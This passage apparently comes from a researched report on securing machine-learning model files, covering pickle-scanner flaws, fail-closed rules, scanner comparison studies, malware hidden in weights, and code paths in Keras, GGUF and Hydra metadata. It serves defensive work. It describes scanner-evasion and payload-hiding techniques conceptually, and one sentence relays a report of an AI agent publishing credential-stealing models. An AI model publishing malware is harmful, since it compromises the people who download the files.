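The February 2026 advisory includes PickleScan's output for a malicious file, which shows an error message followed by a summary with zero scanned files, zero infected files and zero dangerous functions. Someone who looks only at the number of infected files would conclude that the file was clean, even though PickleScan counted no files as scanned.

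PickleScan returns different exit codes for failed and clean scans, but the software that reads them still has to reject the file when a scan fails. Security engineers call this failing closed.

The rule is this strict because an attacker can cause errors on purpose. If the pipeline lets errors through, the attacker doesn't have to find a dangerous function missing from the denylist, only a file that causes a scanner error and still loads. The repeated fixes to PickleScan suggest that such files are not hard to find. JFrog therefore advises organizations to remove a model immediately if an automated scan fails "for any reason". CVE Reports' *The Magician's Trick* (2026) adds that anyone who used a vulnerable version of PickleScan should rescan the PyTorch models they accepted with it.

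Failing closed also works on an unpatched scanner. A contractor still running version 0.0.30 could have stopped files exploiting any of JFrog's three flaws by refusing every file whose scan ended in an error or a "suspicious" rating. The same rule would have stopped the February 2026 attack if the pipeline also rejected any scan that reported zero scanned files. It covers undiscovered flaws too, as long as they end in a visible error.

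The drawback is that harmless files fail too. GCVE's entry for the checksum flaw links to a failing scan on Hugging Face of a text model in the account of Jina AI, an AI company, with nothing to suggest that the model is malicious. A contractor that refused it would frustrate its engineer without having evidence of an attack. The contractor should probably quarantine the file and ask the supplier for a fresh copy, preferably in safetensors. The engineer must not load the file to see what is wrong with it.

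### Cisco's pickle-fuzzer

Cisco, which sells a model scanner as part of its AI Defense product, built a tool called pickle-fuzzer to find these errors before attackers do. Fuzzing means feeding a program many randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. Purely random bytes make poor tests of a pickle scanner because it rejects nearly all of them immediately, before its more complicated code runs.

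Cisco's tool therefore builds pickles that follow the format's rules. It tracks the stack and the memo, which stores objects that the pickle will use again. At each step it picks a random instruction from those valid at that point, and sometimes alters the instruction's arguments. It can produce thousands of files a second and covers every instruction in all six versions of the format.

Cisco first tried the tool on its own scanner and quickly found files that crashed the scanner or made it stop early. It then found similar errors in ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan. The scanners did not check, for example, that an entry in the memo existed or that a value was of a type they could handle. Because separate teams made the same mistakes, the format itself is probably hard to read safely, as Cisco also concludes.

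Cisco also uploaded two of the test files to Hugging Face. ClamAV marked them as suspicious, although Hugging Face doesn't rely on it to detect pickle attacks. Other scanners stayed at "Queued" indefinitely. A pipeline also needs a rule for scans that never finish, because they produce no error and an engineer may take the absence of a warning as permission to use the file.

Cisco reports that two of the three open-source teams responded well. The fixes are in Fickling 0.1.5 and PickleScan 0.0.32, and piwheels dates the PickleScan release to November 14, 2025. Cisco lists no fix for ModelScan.

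The tool generates only pickles, so it would not have found the checksum flaw, which concerns the archive around the pickle. A search for crashes also won't reveal a dangerous function that is missing from a denylist, because the scanner finishes normally and gives the wrong answer. But the tool is free and open-source, so a defense program could run it against a commercial scanner before buying one. If the scanner hangs or crashes on valid pickles, the vendor should fix the problem before delivery.

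### Malicious models in circulation

Most attackers don't seem to need techniques this clever. *From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7 (last updated in July 2026), describes a suspicious Hugging Face account with several malicious PyTorch files. Loading one ran a command that downloaded a Linux remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer from elsewhere. The trojan's operator used a Cloudflare service to hide the location of the controlling server. One of the files fetched the trojan from the same Hugging Face account.

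These files were easy to spot. Hugging Face was already displaying a warning when Rapid7 looked at them, so they could only work on someone who missed or ignored it. Two were 495 bytes long, and the largest of the three that Rapid7 lists was about 1.5 kilobytes, far too small for a useful neural network.

The trojan came from VShell, a toolkit that began as software for authorized security testing. Rapid7 notes that groups with suspected links to the Chinese state, including UNC5174, have used VShell, but it doesn't attribute these files to them. Copies of the toolkit circulate widely, so its presence is weak evidence of who was responsible.

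Malicious models discovered later have moved away from pickle. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models found in a scan of 3.27 million repositories. The main campaign used GGUF files. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) relays JFrog's discovery that an AI agent had published credential-stealing models.

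### A scanner that is six months old

Suppose a team carried PickleScan 0.0.30 onto a closed network at the end of August 2025, when it was the newest version, and updated it at the end of February 2026. According to piwheels' release dates, the team would have skipped eight releases. Its scanner would have had the three flaws JFrog found for the whole six months, and anyone could have read JFrog's demonstrations of them for nearly three of those months.

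The update would not have kept the team fully up to date for long. On March 3, 2026, GitLab's *PickleScan has multiple stdlib modules with direct RCE not in blocklist* (2026) warned that version 1.0.3, then two weeks old, reported no issues for files that used any of at least seven dangerous Python modules. Version 1.0.4 had come out the day before. Its fixes included one for a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10, according to stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan*.

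Teams on closed networks often have to justify each update they bring across the boundary, and a CVE number is an obvious justification. PickleScan's CVE numbers came very late. The parsing error fixed in August 2025 did not get a public CVE entry until June 17, 2026, ten months later. Until then, a team that requested updates only in response to CVE entries would have had no reason to request that one.

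An outdated scanner's gaps are also easy to look up. RadicalNotion.AI's page *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* lists 58 CVE entries for PickleScan since 2025, and 54 of the flaws have a public exploit. None is on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is mildly encouraging, but CISA can list a flaw only if somebody noticed an attack that used it, and these flaws let malicious files pass the scan without raising an alarm.

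The reverse shells that ReversingLabs found and the downloads in Rapid7's files need an internet connection, so they would have failed on an isolated network. Malicious code that deletes or alters files would still work there. And the contractor's own network, where an engineer first loads the model, is usually online.

It is better to scan each file on the connected side, with that day's version of the scanner, just before someone carries it across. The receiving team then only has to compare hashes, and staff can rescan a copy on the connected side without waiting for each scanner update to reach the closed network.

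This doesn't work for every model. If the Army retrains its vehicle detector on classified footage inside the closed network, the new file can't leave for a scan, so the team has only the old scanner. Even without a software update, the team can still refuse every file whose scan ends in an error, a "suspicious" rating or a count of zero scanned files.

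## Comparison tests of scanners and their false alarms

Refusing every file that a scanner labels "suspicious" is practical only if the scanner rarely gives harmless files that label. The trade-off is between the detection rate, the share of malicious files that a tool flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless files that it flags. Several research groups measured both rates between August 2025 and November 2026. Their results for the same tool sometimes differ enormously, mostly because they tested different files.

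### PickleBall and its 336 test models

PickleBall is a restricted loader like PyTorch's weights-only loader, but it has a separate allowlist for each software library. A model made with the text-analysis library flair, for example, should need only the functions that flair's code uses to rebuild a model. PickleBall therefore reads the library's source code, starting from the model's definition. It notes which functions Python would call to rebuild the model, then does the same for every type of object inside it until it finds nothing new. This produces one list of functions and classes that a pickle may import and another of those it may call. In the libraries its developers tested, the first list had 767 to 1,816 entries and the second had 61 to 64.

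The analysis misses some functions because Python programs can attach new attributes to an object while they run. When a file imports something that isn't on the allowed list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This helps because many files contain leftovers from training that aren't needed for predictions. Twelve flair models loaded correctly despite such gaps.

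*PickleBall* tested its loader on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries, each with at least 100 downloads a month, and 84 malicious ones. Two earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the developers made the other two to get past scanners. The paper reports that the loader refused all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%). A model counted as loaded only if it also gave the same answer to a test input with the protection as without it.

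Ali and Case later used the same files to test PickleScan and their own dynamic scanner, ModelShield. The table combines both sets of results, counting a loader's refusal as a flag.

| Tool | Malicious files flagged (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |
| Weights-only loader | 84 | 95 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |
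| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |

The loaders blocked every malicious model but also refused many harmless ones. The dynamic scanners refused few harmless models but let some malicious ones through. ModelTracer missed nearly half of the malicious files, largely because it doesn't treat reading and writing files as a sign of harm.

Both tools' refusals were concentrated in a few libraries. The weights-only loader refused every model from four libraries (flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two generations of YOLO) and none from the other 12. YOLO models, whose files refer to the library's functions by inconsistent names, also accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 refusals. Of the 63 YOLO models in the test, PickleBall loaded only 19 and the weights-only loader loaded none. A program that starts from YOLO weights, as the contractor in the drone example does, should therefore expect much worse results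 than the averages suggest.

PickleBall's perfect detection rate also needs qualification. Most of the malicious files were in the test because another scanner had already found them, so the set probably contains too many obvious attacks. Ali and Case also concluded that one of the 84 files is mislabeled. If that file is harmless, both loaders were wrong to refuse it. PickleBall also isn't fully automatic yet, because the developers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work.

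PickleBall does not stop an attacker from combining permitted functions in a harmful way, although its developers know of no such attack. It also relies on the library's source code, so if someone has tampered with that code, the attacker's functions will end up on the allowlist.

### SafePickle's classifier

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) raises that last objection and proposes a scanner that uses no list of function names. It calculates what share of a file's pickle instructions belongs to each type, and a machine-learning classifier learns which mixtures are typical of malicious files. This is plausible because a short program that runs one command should look different from one that rebuilds hundreds of arrays. The classifier takes under a millisecond per file, compared with 168 milliseconds for PickleScan.

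Ohayon and colleagues converted pickle files from Hugging Face into ordinary Python code and labeled them by hand, 648 as harmless and 79 as malicious. In the test, their best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones. These percentages match a test set of 146 files, with 14 of 16 malicious files caught and 126 of 130 harmless files passed. With only 16 malicious files, one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about six percentage points.

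The paper's main result is an F1 score of 90.01% for SafePickle, against 62.75% for the best existing scanner, but the two figures are not comparable. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real. SafePickle's figure is the average of its F1 scores for malicious and harmless files, while the existing scanners' figures cover malicious files only. On malicious files alone, SafePickle scores about 82%, which is still a clear lead.

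SafePickle did less well on unfamiliar files. When Ohayon and colleagues trained it on their own data and tested it on PickleBall's dataset, it caught 93.0% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones. PickleBall did better, catching 100% of the malicious files and passing 79.8% of the harmless ones. The paper nevertheless gives SafePickle the higher F1 score on this test, which is impossible if both scores were calculated the same way.

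Ohayon and colleagues' results for ModelScan, one of the existing scanners, also look wrong. They report that it flagged every harmless file, both in their own data and in PickleBall's, but PickleBall's developers had counted only 16 false alarms from it. Pradhan and colleagues ran the same revision of ModelScan on 3,000 other harmless models and got no false alarms. Ohayon and colleagues probably made a mistake running the tool or reading its output.

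In a small test on five real malicious files, four of them from the ReversingLabs incident of February 2025, SafePickle caught all five, while PickleScan and ModelScan caught four each. It's less clear how well SafePickle's classifier would do against someone who deliberately changed the mix of instructions in a file. Ohayon and colleagues leave that question to future work. They have published their data but not their code.

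### Five open tools and 6,000 models

The largest comparison is the ShadowPickle study, which Pradhan and colleagues published in July 2026. It used 3,000 harmless files from among the most-liked text-generation models on Hugging Face. The researchers made the malicious files from 1,000 other popular models, preparing three versions of each with three new attacks. All three attacks work only if the victim also installs or downloads code from outside the model file.

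They ran five open tools on these 6,000 files, and also on 85 real malicious models from an earlier survey of Hugging Face.

| Tool | New attacks flagged (of 3,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) | Real malware flagged (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 | 85 |
| Weights-only loader | 2,039 | 54 | 85 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 | 63 |

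PickleScan and ModelScan caught nearly all of the real malware but none of the new attacks. Their denylists contain the functions attackers have mostly used so far, and the new attacks use functions that aren't on them.

PickleScan's result of zero may be slightly unfair. When the researchers uploaded examples to Hugging Face, the site's version of PickleScan marked two of the three attacks as suspicious, so a contractor that blocks both suspicious and dangerous files would probably have stopped many of the 3,000.

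Neither scanner raised a false alarm, but the test favored both of them because Pradhan and colleagues had left out any model that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged. Those scanners include PickleScan and a commercial product related to ModelScan, so files that would have set off a false alarm were less likely to be in the test.

The weights-only loader refused only 39 of the 1,000 files in which the attack replaced the code behind an approved name. It refused every file that used either of the other two attacks.

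Fickling caught every malicious model, but only because it flagged almost every file. It rated just 142 of the 3,000 harmless models as likely safe. It crashed on another 24, which the study counted as harmless files that passed. If every file that failed to scan were blocked, Fickling would have blocked 2,858 harmless models. Qin and colleagues avoid the ambiguity over failed scans by reporting scanning coverage separately in their comparison of scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models.

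Most of Fickling's alarms came from libraries on the weights-only loader's allowlist, so it was flagging ordinary parts of a PyTorch model. After Pradhan and colleagues changed its rules, Fickling rated only four harmless models "likely unsafe" but 2,370 "suspicious", so a buyer that blocks suspicious files would have gained little from the change.

Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, reported in September 2025 that the tool caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of harmless ones. This 1% false-alarm rate came from a test of Fickling's allowlist for AI models, while the 94% rate that Pradhan and colleagues found came from its general safety check. Readers need to know which mode a test used to interpret its false-alarm rate. The 99% may be optimistic because Trail of Bits built the allowlist from public Hugging Face files and tested it on files of the same kind.

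*The Art of Hide and Seek*, published in August 2025, had already identified 22 ways that five AI frameworks can load a pickle, 19 of which existing scanners missed entirely. It also found 133 library functions that an attacker could misuse, with an 89% chance of getting past even the best scanner. The researchers told the vendors, but when Pradhan and colleagues tried 57 models based on such functions, PickleScan flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none.

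### False alarms among 10,000 incoming models

A scanner's false-alarm rate matters more when malicious files are rarer. The best-known estimate of how rare they are comes from Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*. They ran their detection system, MalHug, for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,760. Of the 91, 76 used pickle or a closely related format, and 15 used Keras.

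This count could be too high or too low. Some of the 91 were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm. But MalHug uses Fickling and ModelScan to select files for closer analysis, so it may have missed attacks those tools don't detect. The study that introduced ModelTracer found 14 malicious files in nearly 13,000 models, or roughly one in 900. One in 10,000 is a round number on the low side.

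Suppose a defense program receives 10,000 models, and one of them is malicious. The table shows how many of the 9,999 harmless models each tool would flag, using the false-alarm rates from the two main tests. Where a tool raised no false alarms in a test, the table gives a range.

| Tool | False alarms at the rate in Pradhan and colleagues' test | False alarms at the rate on PickleBall's files |
|---|---|---|
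| PickleScan | 0 to 10 | 635 |
| ModelScan | 0 to 10 | 635 |
| ModelTracer | 0 to 10 | 0 to 118 |
| Weights-only loader | 180 | 3,769 |
| PickleBall | not tested | 2,024 |
| Fickling (general check) | 9,446 | not tested |

There is only one malicious file, so each tool can raise at most one true alarm. Even at the lower rate, a file that the weights-only loader refuses has about a one in 181 chance of being malicious. If an analyst needs half an hour per alarm, 180 alarms take 90 hours, 635 take about eight working weeks, and 9,446 take more than two years. An analyst who has cleared 150 alarms in a row will probably not examine the next one carefully.

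The estimates are ranges because a scanner with no false alarms in a test may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 3,000 harmless files is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 0.1%, or ten false alarms in 10,000 files. PickleBall's test had only 252 harmless files, so the same calculation rules out only rates above about 1.2%, or 118 false alarms in 10,000 files. At ten false alarms for each malicious file, at least ten of every 11 alarms would still be false, but an analyst could check ten alarms in a morning.

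This bound holds only for models like those in the test. ModelTracer's developers counted 72 false alarms among nearly 13,000 models, or about 56 per 10,000, well above the bound of ten. Their models were more varied than those in the test, which were popular text generators that Hugging Face's scanners had already cleared. The weights-only loader's false-alarm rate also depended on the models, at 1.8% in one test and 37.7% in the other. A program would learn more from running a scanner on a few hundred models of the kind it uses than from either published figure.

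False alarms also come in groups, so a large number of them can take less work to resolve than the count suggests. All 95 of the weights-only loader's refusals on PickleBall's files came from four libraries. Someone who studied those libraries and approved their harmless functions could have cleared many of the refusals at once, instead of investigating each file.

Some functions are harmless in one file and dangerous in another. The main example is `getattr`, which caused all 16 of PickleScan's false alarms on PickleBall's files. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of it in model files, and none were malicious. Removing `getattr` from the denylist would leave attackers free to use it. A better rule would check its arguments, as Zhao and colleagues did, to see which attribute of which object the file retrieves.

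### Test files designed to defeat scanners

A scanner vendor could fairly object that Pradhan and colleagues designed their malicious files to get past scanners. A score of zero on such files is weak evidence of how a scanner handles ordinary malware, and PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of the 85 real samples. The attacks also require the victim to install or download something extra, which a careful engineer might refuse to do. The researchers used the scanner versions that were current when they started, including PickleScan 0.0.32 from November 2025, and newer versions of PickleScan were available by the time the study appeared.

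The test on real malware has the opposite bias, though. Zhao and colleagues found those samples with a system built partly on ModelScan, so ModelScan could be expected to recognize them. The true detection rate of these two scanners is probably much closer to 84 of 85 than to zero for the malicious files that criminals and hobbyists upload today, but probably closer to zero for files that someone has prepared carefully.

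The evidence on commercial tools is thin. Pradhan and colleagues could not upload thousands of malicious files to a public site, so they uploaded five to Hugging Face. The scanners from JFrog and Protect AI flagged none of them, nor any of the 15 examples in a second experiment, though all 15 were variations on the same three attacks. These results are good evidence that both products missed those attacks at the time, but they don't provide a detection rate, and the comparison has no published false-alarm rate for either product. A defense buyer could reasonably ask a vendor for results on a few thousand files before signing a contract.

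The objection about specially designed files is weaker for a military buyer than for most others, because a state intelligence service can also keep changing a file until the open scanners find nothing. ReversingLabs writes that attackers who target platforms like Hugging Face are already looking for new, hard-to-detect ways to spread malware. There doesn't seem to be a public report of a state service testing a model file against scanners, but the test takes little effort and a well-funded attacker would be unlikely to skip it.

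The estimate of one malicious model in 10,000 doesn't apply to such an attacker either. It describes uploads to a public site, whereas a state service would send its file to a contractor it had chosen. Malicious files could make up a much larger share of what that contractor receives, and accepting more false alarms for a higher detection rate would then be easier to justify.

Combining tools that work in different ways makes the attacker's job harder. In Pradhan and colleagues' test, the weights-only loader blocked all 2,000 files that used two of the attacks, and ModelTracer flagged 821 of the 1,000 that used the third. Together they would have stopped at least 2,821 of the 3,000 malicious files (94%), with 54 false alarms among the 3,000 harmless ones. Adding PickleScan or ModelScan would not have caught any more of the malicious files.

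An attacker who knew about this combination could also prepare for it. In the experiment with 15 examples, tools least often flagged the files that first checked whether they were running in a virtual machine, which many dynamic scanners use. A contractor therefore has some reason to keep its choice of scanners private and to run the dynamic scanner on a machine that resembles its engineers' computers.

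## Malware hidden in weights and code outside the pickle format

The tools in those tests look for code in a pickle, or for what the code does once it runs. An attacker can also store malware in the weights, which scanners process only as numbers. Formats that don't use pickle often allow code elsewhere, either inside the model file or in files stored with it.

### How much fits in the weights

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and the last bits affect its value least. In the common 32-bit format, changing the last bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into about 0.50000006, a difference too small to affect what a model does. Someone can therefore hide a file in a model by overwriting the last bit of every weight with the file's bits. Researchers call this steganography, which means hiding a message inside something ordinary.

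One bit in each of 7 billion weights provides 875 megabytes, far more than most malware needs. But large language models usually come in 16-bit formats, which have fewer bits to spare. In one of them, bfloat16, changing the lowest bit turns 0.5 into about 0.504. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) overwrote the lowest bits throughout several models and concluded that there is room for hidden data because models store weights more precisely than they need to.

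*EvilModel* (2021) made the threat widely known. It hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image classifier by replacing whole weights that contributed little to the result, and accuracy fell by no more than 1%. The antivirus engines on VirusTotal did not flag the model. A follow-up filled slightly more than 48% of a model with malware, according to *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023).

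MaleficNet came next, developed by researchers at SRI, the Swiss Data Science Center and Sapienza University of Rome, according to SRI's *A new security threat to AI models*. It uses a technique from radio to spread each hidden bit across many weights, changing each weight slightly, and adds error-correcting codes. The payload can then survive changes to some of the weights. The later of the two MaleficNet papers, Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues' *Do You Trust Your Model?*, appeared in a journal at the end of 2025.

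The newest method hides data in the order of a model's weights without changing their values. Swapping two neurons in a layer of a neural network, and making the matching swap in the next layer, doesn't change what the model computes. A layer with *n* neurons has *n*! possible orders, so choosing one of them can encode log₂(*n*!) bits, rounded down. A layer of 26 neurons can hold 88 bits, or 11 bytes. The relevant layers of Mistral 7B, a language model, have 14,336 neurons each. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, stored an animated GIF in a copy of that model and recovered it intact from a safetensors file. The capacity was 714,470 bytes, less than a thousandth of the 875 megabytes above, but enough for smaller malware.

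Detectors exist for the older methods. *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks* (2023) introduced the first detector for data hidden in the lowest bits of a model's weights, but warns that successful detection depends on how much the attacker hides and how cleverly. In *Model X-Ray* (2024), Gilkarov and Dubin built a detector that learns from only a few examples.

Data hidden in the order of neurons is harder to find. Four neurons have 24 possible orders, but a four-bit message needs only 16 of them, so eight never carry a message. A defender who knew how the attacker numbered the orders could accept only models in one of those eight. But if the attacker numbers them with a secret key, the defender can't tell which eight are safe. Wood and Stringer conclude that defenders cannot rely on detection. A defender with a trustworthy copy of the maker's original could expose the change immediately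 by comparing the two files.

### What a hidden payload needs in order to run

Malware hidden in a model's weights does nothing until other code extracts it, because the software that runs the model only uses the weights in calculations and never executes them. In Wood and Stringer's scenario, a small program reads the weights, reassembles the malware and starts it when the model loads. That program might come in a pickle file or a script packaged with the weights, or it might reach the computer separately.

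This lowers the risk considerably for anyone who already keeps untrusted code from running. An attacker who can't run code gains nothing from the hidden bytes, and one who can run code on an ordinary computer can more easily download the malware. That is probably why, as Wood and Stringer note, real attacks through models have typically kept their payloads outside the weights. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* adds that many published methods are becoming less effective because hub scanners readily flag the file and network functions those methods use.

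Hiding a payload in model weights is more useful to an attacker on a closed network, where a download would fail. The payload enters the network inside a file that staff approved, and the attacker then only needs to get a short extraction program in. That program could arrive months later in an unrelated software update.

The extraction program may also look harmless. Wood and Stringer's program consists mainly of ordinary operations on arrays of numbers, with no malicious bytes for an antivirus program to recognize. But the program eventually has to execute what it extracts, and a dynamic scanner could catch it then, provided the extraction happens during the test.

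### Removing a payload without finding it

Some security products rebuild every incoming document from its harmless parts without trying to detect which are malicious. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, applied this idea to pickle files. The user decides which functions to permit, and with which arguments. The tool loads the pickle under those rules, keeps the parts it can rebuild safely, and writes a new pickle or safetensors file. Unlike an ordinary restricted loader, it can recover the safe parts of a file that contains a forbidden import. Gilkarov and Dubin report that it disarmed every attack they tried, including real malware from Hugging Face.

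Rebuilding the file removes serialization attacks but copies the weights, along with any payload hidden in them. Destroying that payload requires changing the weights.

Ordinary work on a model may destroy a hidden payload by accident. Further training (fine-tuning) adjusts weights slightly, pruning sets unimportant ones to zero, and compression (quantization) stores them with fewer bits. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls payloads in the lowest bits inherently fragile and easy to destroy with such routine steps. The contractor in the drone example would probably destroy a simple payload by retraining the detector, without knowing it was there.

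However, defenders can't rely on incidental changes to the weights to destroy a payload. Many low-compute forms of fine-tuning change only a small fraction of the weights, and MaleficNet's designers built it to withstand fine-tuning and pruning. *MEASER* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes payloads that also survive compression, evade an existing detector, and withstand overwriting with random bits unless the defender accepts damage to the model.

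A more deliberate defense is to shuffle the neurons. The model still works because its neurons are interchangeable, which is also what lets an attacker hide data in their order. But a program that extracts the payload from certain positions now gets nonsense. *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) and *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) both proposed this.

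Wood and Stringer tested NeuPerm on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. NeuPerm destroyed every payload in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, but only 77% of MaleficNet payloads in the attention layers, which relate words to one another. It destroyed none in the embeddings, the table that turns words into numbers, because it doesn't move them. In TinyLlama's attention layers, NeuPerm has only four blocks to shuffle, and seven of the 24 possible orders leave at least two blocks where they were. Wood and Stringer's own version moves every weight out of its original place, and it destroyed all the payloads in the same tests. The tests covered MaleficNet and two older methods but not Tan and colleagues' technique.

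In theory, shuffling leaves a model's output unchanged, but computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total. The table shows how often the treated model and the original agreed on the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) in 500 Wikipedia sentences. Wood and Stringer included three common kinds of compression for comparison.

| Change to the model | TinyLlama | Mistral 7B |
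|---|---|---|
| Shuffling (worst of five runs) | 98.69% | 98.61% |
| 8-bit compression (Q8_0) | 97.60% | 98.43% |
| 6-bit compression (Q6_K) | 94.60% | 95.11% |
| 8-bit compression (LLM.int8) | 93.22% | 94.93% |

By this measure, shuffling changes a model less than common compression does. When Wood and Stringer ran TinyLlama with 32-bit numbers, agreement rose to 100.00%, so rounding does seem to be the cause of the differences. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because a changed word can be as good as the original.

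Results from language models are also a poor guide to a vehicle detector. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' work is more relevant because it covers convolutional networks, the type traditionally used for images. They report no loss of accuracy.

Somebody has to write a version of the treatment for each new architecture and extract the weights without running any code that came with them. The treated file no longer matches the maker's hash. Shuffling preserves the model's behavior, including any backdoor. For most programs, it probably makes sense to block code first, then treat the weights of models that come from unknown publishers or are headed for a closed network.

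### Code in Keras, TensorFlow and GGUF files

Malware hidden in weights is still found mostly in research, but malicious code regularly turns up on model hubs, and a scanner built for one file type can miss most of it. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. A competing dynamic scanner, which handles only PyTorch files and monitors only loading, could analyze 12% of the 41. Some of the rest may still have been pickles in other packaging. PickleScan detected 56% of the 41 and ModelScan 29%, even though ModelScan covers more formats.

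Keras models can contain a Lambda layer, which holds a small Python function that the developer wrote for that model. Honest developers use it for minor steps such as rescaling an image. ModelScan and Guardian both cover Keras, but detecting a Lambda layer is easier than determining whether its function is harmful. The function is compiled, so an analyst has to decompile it or run it in isolation to find out.

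TensorFlow's own format, SavedModel, stores a model as a graph of TensorFlow operations. Some of these can read files, write files or send data over a network, so an attack needs no foreign code. Ali and Case tested four published attacks that misuse such operations to leak files, reveal the computer's address, execute code or open a command line, and ModelShield detected all four. ModelScan only compares the operations with a fixed list. Blocking every operation that accesses a file would break ordinary models, so a scanner has to check details such as which file an operation reads.

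In GGUF files, the risk is in the chat template, which sets how a program formats a conversation before passing it to the model. A flaw in the llama_cpp_python library, CVE-2024-34359, let malicious templates run code. Tan and colleagues write that the flaw affected more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face, which presumably means models that people might load with the library, not malicious files.

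Scanner coverage of templates is patchy. Palo Alto Networks says its commercial scanner looks for malicious GGUF templates, but PickleScan concentrates on pickle. Ali and Case class GGUF as a weights-only format, and ModelShield doesn't load it. That looks like a mistake now that attackers have used GGUF files to spread malware, as Düzgün reported.

### Scripts beside the weights

A model with an unusual design often comes with Python scripts that define its layers or prepare its input. These are ordinary programs and can do anything the user can do. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs them only if the user sets an option to trust remote code. But some models won't load without it, and many installation guides tell the reader to turn it on.

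Most model scanners read the model file but not the scripts. Zhao and colleagues' MalHug is a partial exception because it also analyzes scripts that load datasets on Hugging Face. An attack split between a model file and a script can evade a scanner that receives only one of them. Two of the malicious files that ModelShield missed in its test on PickleBall's dataset referred to scripts that weren't in the test set, so the files could do nothing harmful when ModelShield loaded them.

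Scripts are readable, and ordinary code-review tools work on them. The Defense Department's request for "secure code scans" suits scripts much better than weight files. Reviewers need the whole folder, though, along with anything a script downloads when it runs. Gilkarov and Dubin advise organizations to avoid automatic downloads of models and related files.

### The Hydra flaw

In April 2025, Unit 42 warned the makers of three research libraries that an attacker could run code through a model's metadata. Models that depend on these libraries have tens of millions of downloads on Hugging Face.

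| Library | Where the metadata is | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | A configuration file in the same archive as the weights | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS (Salesforce) | A configuration file beside the safetensors file | July 31, 2025 |
| FlexTok (Apple and a Swiss university laboratory) | A configuration file, or the safetensors header itself | June 2025 |

All three libraries use Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta that builds objects from a configuration. The configuration names a Python class, such as a type of layer, and gives its settings, and Hydra creates the object. The libraries' developers seem to have overlooked that Hydra also accepts the name of any Python function, including functions that execute arbitrary text as code, and calls it with whatever arguments the configuration supplies. A pickle can also import and call a function, but here the instruction is in a text file that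 most people would regard as harmless.

By December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used the flaw, although it had apparently been in NeMo since at least 2020 and more than 700 models on Hugging Face use NeMo's format. An attacker would only have to publish a slightly improved version of a popular model with altered metadata, and people often publish improved versions legitimately.

According to Unit 42, Hugging Face does not display this metadata in an accessible way or flag safetensors and NeMo files as potentially unsafe. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT EXDIR 101* describes a check for suspicious Hydra instructions in both formats, but this is the vendor's description of its own product. A scanner that looks only for pickles would miss such instructions. A dynamic scanner could detect them only if it loaded the model with the vulnerable library, since other software would read the same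 metadata without running anything.

The three libraries now use allowlists. NeMo's is stricter than a list of names. It imports the object and then checks what the name refers to, because a permitted package can give access to a dangerous function. Hydra's developers first used a denylist that compared exact names, which Unit 42 found trivial to evade. PickleScan had a similar weakness, CVE-2025-10157.

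Hydra received its own CVE number in August 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026) lists model metadata as one attack route and version 1.3.4 as the fix. But Hydra's *Execution whitelist*, the project's security documentation, warns that the denylist in the 1.3 series may not stop every attack and that users must still trust the configuration. A program office that checks only for known vulnerabilities would therefore consider version 1.3.4 safe, even if its software still passes untrusted metadata to Hydra.

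Hydra 1.4 adds an allowlist that application developers have to fill in, and version 1.5 is to remove the denylist as a fallback. Version 1.4 was still a release candidate in late August 2026. Unit 42 found more than 100 Python libraries in use by Hugging Face models in October 2025, and almost 50 of them rely on Hydra in some way, so the three repaired libraries may not be the only ones with the problem.

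NeMo has had other flaws since. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, describes one that lets an attacker's code run when a user imports a malicious model, and Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reports another in how NeMo loads saved models. For files like these, updating the library matters at least as much as scanning the model.

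### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

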